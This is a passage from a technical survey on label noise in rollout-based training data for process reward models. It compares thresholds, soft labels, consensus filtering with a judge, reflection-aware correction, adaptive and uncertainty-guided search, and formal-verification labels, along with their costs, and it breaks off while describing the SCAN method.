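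Using only the last score turns a PRM into an ORM in practice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from a PRM's intended purpose. The last step's label is the same as an ORM's, so it needs no rollouts. A team that wants a model only for picking answers should first train an ORM on the same solutions, and run rollouts only if the step labels improve on it.

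## Do more rollouts, other thresholds or soft labels remove the noise?

More rollouts, other thresholds and soft labels change which mistakes the labels contain, but none removes the bias that comes from the completer. All three rely on the number of rollouts that succeeded, and that number can be the same for a correct step from which the completer rarely reaches the right answer and a wrong step that it sometimes repairs.

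### More rollouts

Extra rollouts reduce sampling error but not bias. With soft labels, sampling error matters less than it seems, because a PRM learns to predict the average label. That average is the success rate $p_t$ whether each label comes from one rollout or a hundred. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore use fewer rollouts per step and label more solutions.

With hard labels, extra rollouts also reduce false negatives but increase false positives. A team could avoid this by requiring a fixed share of rollouts to succeed, such as half. Extra rollouts would then make the labels more consistent, but a correct step with a success rate of 0.1 would consistently be labeled 0.

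### Stricter thresholds

Requiring more than one successful rollout to label a step correct should reduce false positives, since a completer seldom repairs the same mistake in most of its rollouts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their 3 million samples, with eight rollouts per step. The trained PRM's ProcessBench F1 was 40.2 when they required one or two successes, then fell with each further increase, to 29.5 when they required all eight. Best-of-8 accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.4%.

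False negatives are the likely reason. The table gives the chance of a wrong label with eight rollouts for three invented steps: a correct step on an easy problem, a correct step on a hard problem, and a wrong step that the completer sometimes repairs.

| Successes required | Correct step, success rate 0.7 | Correct step, success rate 0.3 | Wrong step, success rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
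| 2 | below 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.94 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 |

Requiring four successes in eight rollouts works well for the easy problem and the wrong step, but it mislabels the correct step on the hard problem 81% of the time. Requiring all eight rollouts to succeed mislabels nearly every correct step. A stricter threshold also shortens the solutions, because the team deletes all steps after the first one labeled 0. If all eight rollouts must succeed, a correct solution whose first step fails in one of them would contribute only a single wrong label.

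Under the loosest rule, the PRM already flagged errors in 72% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, up from 59% for the PRM trained on 860,000 samples. Labeling more correct steps as 0 would probably have made this worse.

### Soft labels

Soft labels avoid the choice of a threshold, but they made no difference to error detection when models were trained on the unfiltered 3 million samples. Soft and hard labels both gave a ProcessBench F1 of 40.2, with similar accuracies on each part of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues think the noise was too high for any difference to show.

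A difference between hard and soft labels appeared after consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if a judge and the rollouts agree on where its first error is. On the remaining 1.5 million samples, hard labels scored 66.5 and soft labels 49.3. Best-of-8 accuracy was 67.2% with hard labels and 65.4% with soft labels.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons. A step is either correct or wrong, so a label below 1 on a correct step makes correct and wrong steps harder to tell apart. Eight rollouts also give a noisy estimate of the success rate.

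The first reason probably matters more, because filtering does little to reduce the bias in soft labels. It removes many solutions with wrong hard labels, but the soft labels on the solutions it keeps still measure the completer's ability. For example, if a correct step has two successes out of eight and the judge agrees that it is correct, its hard label of 1 is right, but its soft label is still 0.25.

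Some of the F1 gap could also come from the cut-off score below which a step counts as wrong, since a PRM that predicts success rates will give many correct steps low scores. The cut-off cannot explain the best-of-8 gap, because best-of-*N* doesn't use one.

### The same choices for PRMs that read images

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* tested thresholds and soft labels on a training set of 565,000 solutions to problems with images. The set has 16 rollouts per step, and only 3.6% of its steps have a hard label of 0. The study retrained two models on this set and tested them on VisualProcessBench, which has about 27,000 human-labelled steps. Its results are F1 scores over single steps, so they are not comparable with ProcessBench F1.

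| Label | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if at least one rollout succeeds | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| 1 if at least two succeed | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| 1 if at least three succeed | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Soft | 61.5 | 62.2 |

Stricter thresholds hurt again, and soft labels did worst even with twice as many rollouts as in the Alibaba study. The paper also argues that positive steps with very low success rates behave like wrong steps with flipped labels. If that were true of most of them, a stricter threshold should have helped, because it relabels them as negative.

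The argument starts from a simple model of label noise. Let $\phi$ be a vector that represents a step inside the PRM, and let $q$ be the probability that an ideal PRM would give to the step being correct. The true label is 1 with probability $q$, and noise flips it with probability $\eta$, which is below one half. For a label $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the ideal parameters is $(q-y)\phi$. This is the quantity that training uses to adjust the model. Its average squared size is

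$$q(1-q)\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

with clean labels, and

$$\big[(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta\big]\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

with noisy ones.

The paper treats the part containing $q(1-q)$ as useful signal and the added flip rate $\eta$ as noise. For $q = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the bracket rises from 0.09 to 0.218, of which 0.2 is noise. On this account, large training sets help less than expected because noisy gradients limit training more than a shortage of examples does.

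The gradient's squared size doesn't show its direction, though. At the ideal parameters, the average gradient is zero with clean labels and $\eta(2q-1)\phi$ with flipped ones, which pulls the scores towards 0.5. Using the same flip rate for every step keeps the scores in order, so this noise model doesn't cover cases where wrong steps on easy problems outscore correct steps on hard ones.

The paper sets the flip rate of a positive step to its estimate of the probability that the step's true success rate is below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.25 and all success rates are equally likely beforehand, this probability is 95% after one success in 16 rollouts and about 1% after eight. But on a hard problem, most correct steps may have a low success rate.

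### Choosing solutions by their labels

The paper's remedy is to select solutions and leave their labels alone. It gives each solution $x$ a Balanced-Information Score,

$$\text{BIS}(x) = \big[p_{\text{pos}}(1-p_{\text{pos}}) + \alpha\big]\,R,$$

where $p_{\text{pos}}$ is the share of steps with a hard label of 1 and $R$ is the average soft label of those steps. If there are none, $R$ is 1. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.05, keeps solutions without mixed labels from scoring zero. The method ranks the solutions within each source dataset and keeps the top fraction, so it needs no new rollouts.

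Suppose a five-step solution has three positive steps. If the soft labels of those three steps average 0.75, the solution scores (0.24 + 0.05) × 0.75 = 0.22. If they average 0.125, it scores 0.04. A solution with five positive steps averaging 0.95 scores 0.05, so the rule ranks it above the mixed solution whose positive labels are unreliable, averaging 0.125.

| Training data | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
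|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Random 5% | 63.3 | 53.5 |
| Top 5% by score | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Random 10% | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Top 10% by score | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Random 25% | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Top 25% by score | 65.5 | 65.5 |

For the InternVL model, training on a tenth of the data matched training on the full set. When the PRM chose among 16 solutions per problem, training it on the top 25% of the data gave higher accuracy than training it on everything, by 0.7 to 2 points across all four benchmarks. Selecting data this way substantially reduces training compute, but developers still have to generate rollouts for the full dataset before they can rank it.

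### Is it better to relabel doubtful steps or discard them?

A stricter threshold relabels a low-success step as negative, while the selection rule tends to leave out the whole solution. Suppose 100 positive steps each have one successful rollout, and 60 of them are actually correct. Keeping the positive labels leaves 40 wrong labels in the training data, and relabelling the steps as negative leaves 60. Discarding the steps adds no wrong labels, but it loses 60 correct steps from which the completer rarely reached the right answer.

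Relabelling steps as wrong therefore helps only if more than half of them are wrong. The threshold results suggest that this is usually not the case. In the Alibaba sweep, relabelling the steps with exactly one success left F1 unchanged, as we would expect if about half of them were correct. Relabelling steps with more successes, which are more likely to be correct, lowered F1. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* gives a similar explanation. Steps with low success rates include both false positives and correct but hard steps, and a stricter threshold turns the hard steps into false negatives.

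So the two findings are compatible. A low-success step can be a poor positive example and, on average, an even worse negative one.

The evidence that discarding such steps helps is weaker, because the selection rule also favours solutions that contain both kinds of label. The study separated the two factors with the InternVL model, keeping 25% of the solutions each time:

| Selection rule | F1 |
|---|---|
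| Random | 63.4 |
| Highest average soft label on positive steps | 62.8 |
| Solutions with both labels first | 64.7 |
| Lowest average soft label | 64.2 |
| Both factors, by the score | 65.5 |

Choosing reliable positives alone did slightly worse than choosing at random, while choosing even the solutions with the lowest soft labels did better than random. Most of the benefit seems to come from including more negative steps. Adding reliability to the mixed-label rule gained 0.8 points, which could be partly chance, since scores under random selection sometimes fell as the amount of data increased. One model scored 0.5 points higher with 5% of the data than with 10%, and the other scored 2.2 points higher with 10% than with 15%.

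A cleaner test would be to train three models on the same solutions, with the low-success steps labelled positive for one, labelled negative for another and left out of the loss for the third. Neither study reports this comparison.

### Adaptive rollouts

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to use rollouts more carefully in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*. They modified the binary search that Luo and colleagues used to find the first error, starting it earlier in the solution for hard questions and later for easy ones, because errors in 22,000 wrong solutions followed this pattern. They also varied the number of rollouts by question, starting with 16 and adding more until at least 10 succeeded.

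They measured the cost of labelling 800 wrong solutions:

| Search | Steps checked | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step in order | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Halving | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive halving | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

The adaptive search generated 64% fewer tokens than checking the steps in order, and 36% fewer than ordinary halving. It checked only 3% fewer steps than ordinary halving, so nearly all of the 36% reduction came from drawing fewer rollouts per step. The other two methods drew a fixed 48 rollouts per step, six times as many as Math-Shepherd, and the reductions would be smaller against a baseline that drew fewer.

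These changes affect compute and sampling error, but Sun and colleagues also changed the labelling rule in a way that can reduce bias. They divide the estimated success rate after a step by the estimate for the question alone, and label the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. Unlike a fixed threshold, this rule adjusts for the question's difficulty. A step with a success rate of 0.08 is labelled correct on a hard question with a rate of 0.1. If the question is easy, with a rate of 0.9, even a step with a rate of 0.3 is labelled incorrect, although two or three of its eight rollouts would typically succeed.

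The ratio still depends on the completer. If a valid but awkward step lowers the success rate from 0.6 to 0.2, as in the example of squaring an equation too early, the ratio is 0.33 and the step counts as wrong. The rule can also miss a serious mistake late in a solution. If the success rate starts at 0.3, rises to 0.9 after several correct steps, and falls to 0.4 after an error, the ratio is 1.33 and the wrong step passes. A panel of human experts chose the 0.5 cut-off after the team compared the ratio with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K, but the team lacked the resources to test how other values affect the data.

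Sun and colleagues argue that simple counting depends too much on chance, so they weight each rollout by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the completer. This change is harder to justify, because sampling already produces likely rollouts more often. The plain share of successes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the success rate, and the weighted share generally isn't. If four correct rollouts each have a weight of 0.2 and four wrong ones each have a weight of 0.4, the weighted estimate is 0.33 instead of 0.5.

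The resulting dataset has 50,000 labelled steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter PRM scored 35.5 on ProcessBench when trained on it, 26.6 when trained on Math-Shepherd's data and 41.1 when trained on PRM800K. The new dataset gave a clear improvement over Math-Shepherd's with far less data, but the datasets also differ in their generators, completers and balance of correct and wrong steps, so the comparison can't show how much the new labelling rule contributed.

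### Checking the most uncertain steps first

Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, reduce the computation further by using the generator's uncertainty to choose which steps to check first. For each solution with a wrong answer, they compute the uncertainty of every step from the probabilities the generator gave to its tokens. They then check the steps in order of how much uncertainty rose from the previous step, starting with the largest rise. They stop at the first step they check whose estimated success rate is below that of the question alone. They label every earlier step in the solution 1, and that step and all later ones 0.

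On 1,500 solutions, this method checked 52% fewer steps than the adaptive halving search, sampled 34% fewer rollouts and generated 40% fewer tokens. It needed about 1.4 checks per solution with a wrong answer.

However, the step it finds may not be the first error. If the first error is at step 3 but uncertainty rises most at step 5, the search may stop at step 5 and label steps 3 and 4 as correct. When a solution's final answer is correct, the method also labels every step as correct without drawing any rollouts. This saves computation, but every wrong step in such a solution becomes a false positive.

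Han and colleagues compared the two searches on the same 40,000 solutions. The PRM scored 40.3 on ProcessBench when trained on labels from the uncertainty search and 40.7 when trained on labels from adaptive halving. When they placed the error at a random step instead, the score fell to 23.5. The uncertainty search, which uses less compute, therefore kept nearly all the useful information about where the errors were, but its labels were no better than those from adaptive halving.

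Both scores are also close to the 40.1 and 40.2 that Zhang and colleagues got from 860,000 and 3 million samples with the same base model. The match may be a coincidence, since the solutions and completers differ, but it suggests that careful selection can save much data and computation while the labels' bias still limits the result.

### Entropy-regularised targets

A proposal from December 2024 replaces the soft label with a curved function of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, a different team from the one at Alibaba, start from a common practice in reinforcement learning. Developers reward a policy for correct answers but penalise it for moving too far from the model it started as. From this objective the team derives a target for each step,

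$$r_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda o}\big].$$

Here $o$ is the outcome of a rollout by the starting model, 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that is larger when the penalty is weaker. Since $o$ is 1 with probability $p_t$, the average inside the logarithm is $1 - p_t + p_t e^{\lambda}$, so

$$r_t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\big[1 + p_t(e^{\lambda}-1)\big].$$

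The target always rises with $p_t$, from 0 when the completer never succeeds to 1 when it always does. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the target becomes the success rate. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, it becomes 1 for any success rate above zero. The team estimates $p_t$ from 16 rollouts, so these two limits are the ordinary soft and hard labels, respectively.

| Successes out of 16 | Soft label | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 15$ | Hard label |
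|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The target therefore depends on the completer exactly as the success rate does. If a wrong step has a success rate of 0.2 and a correct step has a success rate of 0.1, the wrong step gets the higher target for every value of $\lambda$.

The curve can still affect the trained PRM, because a PRM averages over steps it does not distinguish. Suppose half the steps in one group have a success rate of 0.8 and the rest 0, while every step in another group has a rate of 0.35. With soft labels, the first group has the higher average, 0.40 against 0.35. With $\lambda = 15$, the second group does, 0.93 against 0.49. If only the steps with a rate of 0 are wrong, the ranking with $\lambda = 15$ is better. If those steps are correct but the completer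 cannot finish the solution from them, the first group should perhaps score higher.

The best value of $\lambda$ was 1 or 2 for MATH and 15 for GSM8K. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report best-of-*N* gains of about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 to 3 points on MATH. They also used each PRM to pick the best of 16 answers to each training question, then fine-tuned the generator on the picks. On MATH, a Mistral model rose from 28.6% to 30.1% with soft labels, 32.0% with hard labels and 32.8% with the new target. A DeepSeek model rose from 42.8% to 43.2%, 43.6% and 44.2%, in the same order. These tests all measure final answers, so they do not show whether the new target makes a PRM better at finding wrong steps.

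## Can a second model filter or correct the labels?

A judge model reads the step itself, so it can provide evidence that counting successful rollouts cannot. Some teams use a judge to throw out solutions with doubtful labels or to change the labels. Others have stopped using rollouts altogether.

### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, placed the first error at the same step or both indicated no error. This kept about 350,000 of their 860,000 samples, or 40%.

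| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts and judge agree | 350,000 | 46.3 | 65.7 |

Filtering raised F1 by 6.2 points with less than half the data, but the result was no better than using the judge's labels on the full dataset.

Filtering the set of 3 million samples raised F1 by 26 points, to 66.5. Adding more unfiltered data had barely helped, but increasing the filtered samples from 350,000 to 1.5 million added 20 points. The two sets differ somewhat in their generators, but cleaner labels seem to let a PRM benefit from more data.

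The released 7-billion-parameter PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter version scores 78.3. Both follow the same recipe as the experimental run, so the smaller model's 7-point lead over that run probably comes from details of the data or training. On best-of-8, the smaller model reached 67.6% and beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks. But with solutions from a 72-billion-parameter generator, it was slightly behind majority voting, at 69.9% against 70.2%.

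### Which solutions does the filter discard?

The table shows what happens to five kinds of solution. "None" means that the method found no error.

| Solution | Rollouts | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious error at step 3, which the completer cannot repair | 3 | 3 | Kept with the right label |
| Error at step 3, which the completer repairs until step 5 | 5 | 3 | Discarded, although the judge is right |
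| No error, but the completer fails from step 2 | 2 | None | Discarded, although the judge is right |
| Wrong final answer, but the judge misses the error | 3 | None | Discarded, although the rollouts are right |
| Right final answer, and both miss a flawed step | None | None | Kept with the wrong label |

The filter removes every solution that the judge approved but that has a wrong final answer, because its last step always has a hard label of 0. A developer could remove these solutions without rollouts by comparing each final answer with the known answer.

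Some solutions reach the correct answer despite a flawed step. If the judge finds the flaw, the rollouts usually disagree and the filter drops the solution. If the judge misses it, the flawed step enters the training set labeled as correct. Zhang and colleagues report that their released 7-billion-parameter PRM still found the error in 53.9% of such solutions in ProcessBench, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. The released model probably learned to do this from solutions with wrong answers, since an algebra error looks the same whether or not a later mistake cancels it.

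The filter is also less likely to keep long solutions. Suppose each correct step has a 5% chance of a false negative, independently of the others, and the judge approves every correct solution. Then the filter keeps 81% of correct four-step solutions, but only 54% of correct twelve-step solutions. False negatives are more likely on hard problems, so the filtered set probably contains too few correct solutions to the problems where PRMs perform worst.

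### How much of the gain comes from the judge?

The filter keeps only labels that the judge also gave, so the filtered set is a subset of the judge-labelled data, and the rollouts only determine which solutions stay in it. In the 860,000-sample test, the whole gain over rollout labels could be distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Ding and colleagues describe labelling with a large model as distillation, and Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to such labels for that reason in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*.

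The rollouts may still have helped by selecting the more useful 40% of the judge's labels. Training a PRM on 350,000 judge-labelled solutions chosen at random would test this. If that PRM also scored about 46, the rollouts did not improve the selection.

The larger runs are harder to explain by imitation alone, because the trained models outperformed the judge. The judge scores 61.2 on ProcessBench, 12 points below the released 7-billion-parameter PRM. On OlympiadBench, the judge locates 38.7% of first errors and the PRM locates 55.7%, although the PRM raises more false alarms.

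One possible reason is that rollouts use the known answer, which the judge's prompt does not include. Another is that training on many labels averages out mistakes that the judge makes only some of the time. Zhang and colleagues do not report a PRM trained on the judge's labels for all 3 million samples, so we cannot tell from their results how much the rollouts contributed. Checking the final answer, which takes little compute, might have provided much of the benefit.

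### Reflection-aware label correction

Xie and colleagues keep the solutions and change the labels. They use a judge model to check whether each successful rollout reached the right answer by explicitly revising or rejecting the step being labeled. If it did, they count that rollout as a failure for that step and recompute the label.

Write $f_k = 1$ if the judge finds such a revision in rollout $k$, and 0 otherwise. The corrected hard label is

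$$\tilde{y}_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k=1,\dots,K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]\,(1-f_k).$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts from the wrong step in the problem about Mia's change, "Together that is 12 + 10 = 24 dollars", reach 28. One continues, "Wait, 12 + 10 is 22, so the change is 28 dollars." The other continues, "The change is 50 − 22 = 28 dollars." The judge rejects the first rollout because it openly corrects the sum, but keeps the second because it contains no explicit revision. One success remains, so the hard label is still 1. If the second rollout had also openly corrected the sum, no successes would remain and the label would change to 0.

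| Rollouts that revise the step | Successes counted | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| One | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Both | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

A single repair that the judge misses is therefore enough to preserve a false positive. In the earlier example, a wrong step with a success rate of 0.2 had an 83% chance of a false positive over eight rollouts. If the judge independently rejects each success with 80% probability, the chance falls to 1 − 0.96⁸, or 28%. If it rejects each with only 50% probability, the chance is still 57%.

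Lucky guesses and errors that cancel out can also pass, because neither involves an explicit revision. False negatives remain too, since the method never changes a 0 to a 1. Xie and colleagues leave them to a later stage of training, in which the PRM revises its own labels.

### Does the correction make the labels more accurate?

Xie and colleagues repeated their PRM800K test with two general-purpose models as judges. The figures are step-level F1, multiplied by 100.

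| Completer | No judge | 7B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.8 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 65.0 | 71.7 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67.4 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 67.1 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 55.1 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 54.9 | 68.0 | 63.4 |

The 7-billion-parameter judge raised F1 by 3.3 to 16.4 points. The gains were largest for the three general-purpose completers, which had missed the most errors. The 14-billion-parameter judge gave a higher F1 for four completers and a lower F1 for three.

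However, the larger judge matched or beat the smaller one on accuracy for all seven completers. The difference comes from how many labels each judge changed. The following percentages are derived from the published figures and assume that F1 measures how well the labels identify incorrect steps, as the earlier analysis of this test suggests. With the 32-billion-parameter completer, the smaller judge changed about 22% of all labels from 1 to 0. Of those 22 percentage points, 13 were errors that the rollouts had missed and 9 were correct steps. The larger judge changed about 8% of the labels, and roughly three-quarters of its changes were right.

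By this calculation, between 58% and 71% of the smaller judge's changes were right across the seven completers. This suggests that the method, which Xie and colleagues call a high-precision filter, adds many false negatives while removing false positives. A developer who wants to avoid penalising correct steps would do better with the larger judge.

The prompt may explain some of these mistakes. The method's definition covers only explicit revisions, but the judge's instructions are to decide whether the step is correct and to use any later correction as evidence. A judge following these instructions could catch a silent repair, but it could also misjudge the mathematics and reject a correct step that no rollout revised. Part of the F1 gain may therefore come from ordinary step judging. Running the same judge without the rollouts would help separate this effect from that of detecting revisions.

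### What the correction does to the PRM

Xie and colleagues trained PRMs on 128,000 solutions, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as both the completer and the smaller judge. The 7-billion-parameter PRM's average ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3. Each cell below gives accuracy on flawed solutions, then accuracy on error-free ones.

| Part | Rollout labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.2 / 92.7 | 55.6 / 94.5 |
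| MATH | 21.5 / 77.8 | 41.9 / 78.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.6 / 60.1 | 22.5 / 61.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 12.9 / 54.6 | 20.8 / 55.7 |

These accuracies give average F1 scores of 31.1 and 47.0, which differ slightly from the published averages, but the improvement is large either way. Nearly all of it comes from better accuracy on flawed solutions, as expected from a method that removes false positives. On the two olympiad-level parts, the PRM still flagged errors in about 40% of the error-free solutions, which suggests that false negatives remained a serious problem.

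With a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, average F1 rose from 26.0 to 32.4, but accuracy on error-free solutions fell on all four parts. On GSM8K it dropped from 89.3% to 76.2%. The smaller PRM may have been more sensitive to the false negatives that the judge added.

Individual scores changed in two printed examples. In one, a solution wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The PRM trained on rollout labels gave this step 89 out of 100, and the one trained on corrected labels gave it 43. In the base-3 subtraction problem, the score for correctly converting 212 to 23 rose from 40 to 91. This increase is harder to explain, because the correction can only lower labels. It may be an indirect effect of cleaner training data, or chance.

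Best-of-8 accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 74.7% on solutions from a 14-billion-parameter generator, but majority voting reached 75.8% on the same solutions. Across the four generators tested, the corrected PRM gained 1.1 to 5.4 points. It tied majority voting once and never beat it.

### Labelling with a judge alone

Developers who trust a judge can use it without rollouts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) turns the judge's probabilities into a training objective. The method needs neither step labels nor known final answers, so it also works on problems that rollouts cannot label.

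A judge is also useful when rollouts are hard to run. In a dialogue, for example, a rollout may need replies from a real user. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses a judge in such cases, but warns that this is less robust than using rollouts and adds label noise. It suggests calibrating the judge and combining several assessments.

UniversalPRM (2025) got its labels by majority vote across several judge prompts. According to *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), it set a new record on ProcessBench for PRMs of its size, but its annotation costs were still considerable. That paper reduces these costs by training a PRM with several output heads, which estimate how uncertain it is about each solution. A strong reasoning model then labels only the uncertain solutions.

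Judges have improved since Zhang and colleagues' experiments. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) prompted four commercial models to label every step. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 84.5 and 84.9 on ProcessBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8. The judge used for consensus filtering scored 61.2, though with a different prompt. About 14% of the individual human annotations in ProcessBench disagree with the final label, so scores near 85 may be close to the limit of what the benchmark can measure.

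A stronger judge weakens the case for rollouts because it leaves fewer mistakes for them to catch. But several judges may still make the same mistakes. On a separate set of 200 proofs, all four commercial models disagreed with the reference labels on the same 26 proofs. Some of those labels may be wrong, but where the models were wrong, a majority vote among them would have kept the error.

Generative PRMs write out an analysis of each step before giving a verdict, as a judge does, but developers train them for the task. That training can still expose them to rollout noise. *StepWiser* (2025) trains such a model by reinforcement learning on step labels that come from rollouts, so a false positive can reward the model for arguing that a wrong step is correct. Generative PRMs also take more computation to run. Kamoi and colleagues say that checking a solution this way often takes several times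 as much computation as generating it.

### Labels from formal verification

A formal verifier uses fixed rules to check whether a step follows from stated premises, so the label does not depend on a completer or a judge. Kamoi and colleagues had language models write solutions in formal notation and checked each step with Z3, an automated logic solver, or Isabelle, a proof assistant.

Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and the goal is to prove C. A solution first derives B from "A implies B" and "A". The solver searches for a case in which both premises are true and B is false, finds none, and labels the step correct. The solution then derives C from "B" and "A implies B". The solver finds a counterexample, in which A and B are true and C is false, so it labels the step 0. C does follow from the original premises, but this step cites the wrong one. A completer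 would probably still reach the right conclusion.

The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. On ProcessBench, Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one. For a model based on Qwen 2.5 7B, this rose from 75.9% before training to 85.8% after, even though ProcessBench solutions are in ordinary language. Best-of-7 accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose less, from 64.8% to 66.2%.

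On three general reasoning tasks, a PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B reached 80.0% with these labels, while two PRMs with rollout labels and the same base model reached 74.0% and 77.2%. The solutions also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label noise. Formal labels can also make a PRM too strict. In one example, a solution reasonably rounds 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for an integer, and training lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68.

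Ordinary proofs are harder to label because someone first has to express them formally. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write each step twice, in plain language and in code for Lean, another proof assistant. Lean checked the code, and a second model call decided whether the first failure was a mathematical error or only a coding problem. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

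This makes Lean's check exact, but the label on the plain-language step still depends on a model. Claude Opus 5 audited 99 proofs from the unfiltered data without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The team then removed the error types that mostly came from coding problems. In each of the two largest remaining types, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Lean labels therefore seem to have few false positives but many false negatives.

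The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning on either these labels or the human labels in PRM800K. The accuracy measure differs between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
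| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

Training on Lean labels gave better results on four benchmarks, including two sets of difficult proofs from other teams. It hardly helped on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble PRM800K and whose labelling is more lenient about missing justifications. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train on the same proofs with labels from a judge, so they cannot separate the effect of the Lean labels from the effect of training on proofs.

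### What do the alternatives cost?

Kamoi and colleagues compare methods by the number of model calls per solution. Rollout labelling takes eight calls per step, or 48 for a six-step solution, while formal verification takes one call to write the solution. Consensus filtering takes one judge call in addition to the rollouts.

Reflection-aware correction adds many more model calls, because the judge reads each successful rollout separately. Xie and colleagues' 128,000 solutions contain about 1 million steps, so eight rollouts per step make 8 million. If half succeed, the judge has to read 4 million. For hard labels, a developer could avoid most of these calls by stopping at the first successful rollout that the judge accepts, since one is enough to keep the label at 1.

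Counting calls can understate the cost of judges, because one call to a large model may cost as much as many calls to a small one. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports that using Claude Sonnet 5 to find the first wrong step in tasks from four benchmarks cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 tasks. At those prices, labelling 860,000 solutions would cost about $9,000 to $23,000.

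Rollouts from a small completer could cost less. With six steps per solution and eight rollouts per step, the same set needs about 41 million rollouts. At 366 tokens each, the average in Sun and colleagues' step-by-step search, that is 15 billion tokens, or about $1,500 at an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens. A strong judge is therefore not necessarily cheaper, but it may still be the better choice if its labels are much more accurate.

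Using the same judge as the reward model is slow and expensive. It took a median of 7 to 10 seconds per task, while the paper's small trained scorer took about 0.3 seconds and cost $0.06 to $0.73 per 1,000 tasks. A policy may generate millions of solutions during reinforcement learning, so developers have good reason to pay for a judge's labels once and train a smaller PRM on them.

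## Can the completer's own success rate be used to clean the labels?

A completer that rarely solves a question doesn't reliably show which steps of a solution are correct. Ding and colleagues use this fact in SCAN (self-denoising Monte Carlo annotation) to clean rollout labels without a judge. They measure how often the completer solves each question from scratch, drop the questions it usually fails, and use that success rate to adjust some of the remaining labels.

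They use "self-confidence" to mean the completer's success rate from the question alone, written $p_0$ earlier. Estimating it requires the known answer. The name is slightly misleading, because the model never outputs an estimate of its own confidence.

### How SCAN builds a training set

1. Sample 64 or 128 solutions to each question and compute the share with a correct final answer. This is the self-confidence estimate.
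2. Keep only the questions whose self-confidence is above a cut-off.
3. Treat every step as correct in the solutions that reach the right answer, without drawing any rollouts.
4. For each solution with a wrong answer, draw eight rollouts from every step in order, and stop at the first step where all eight fail.
5. Adjust the labels near that step and train the PRM.

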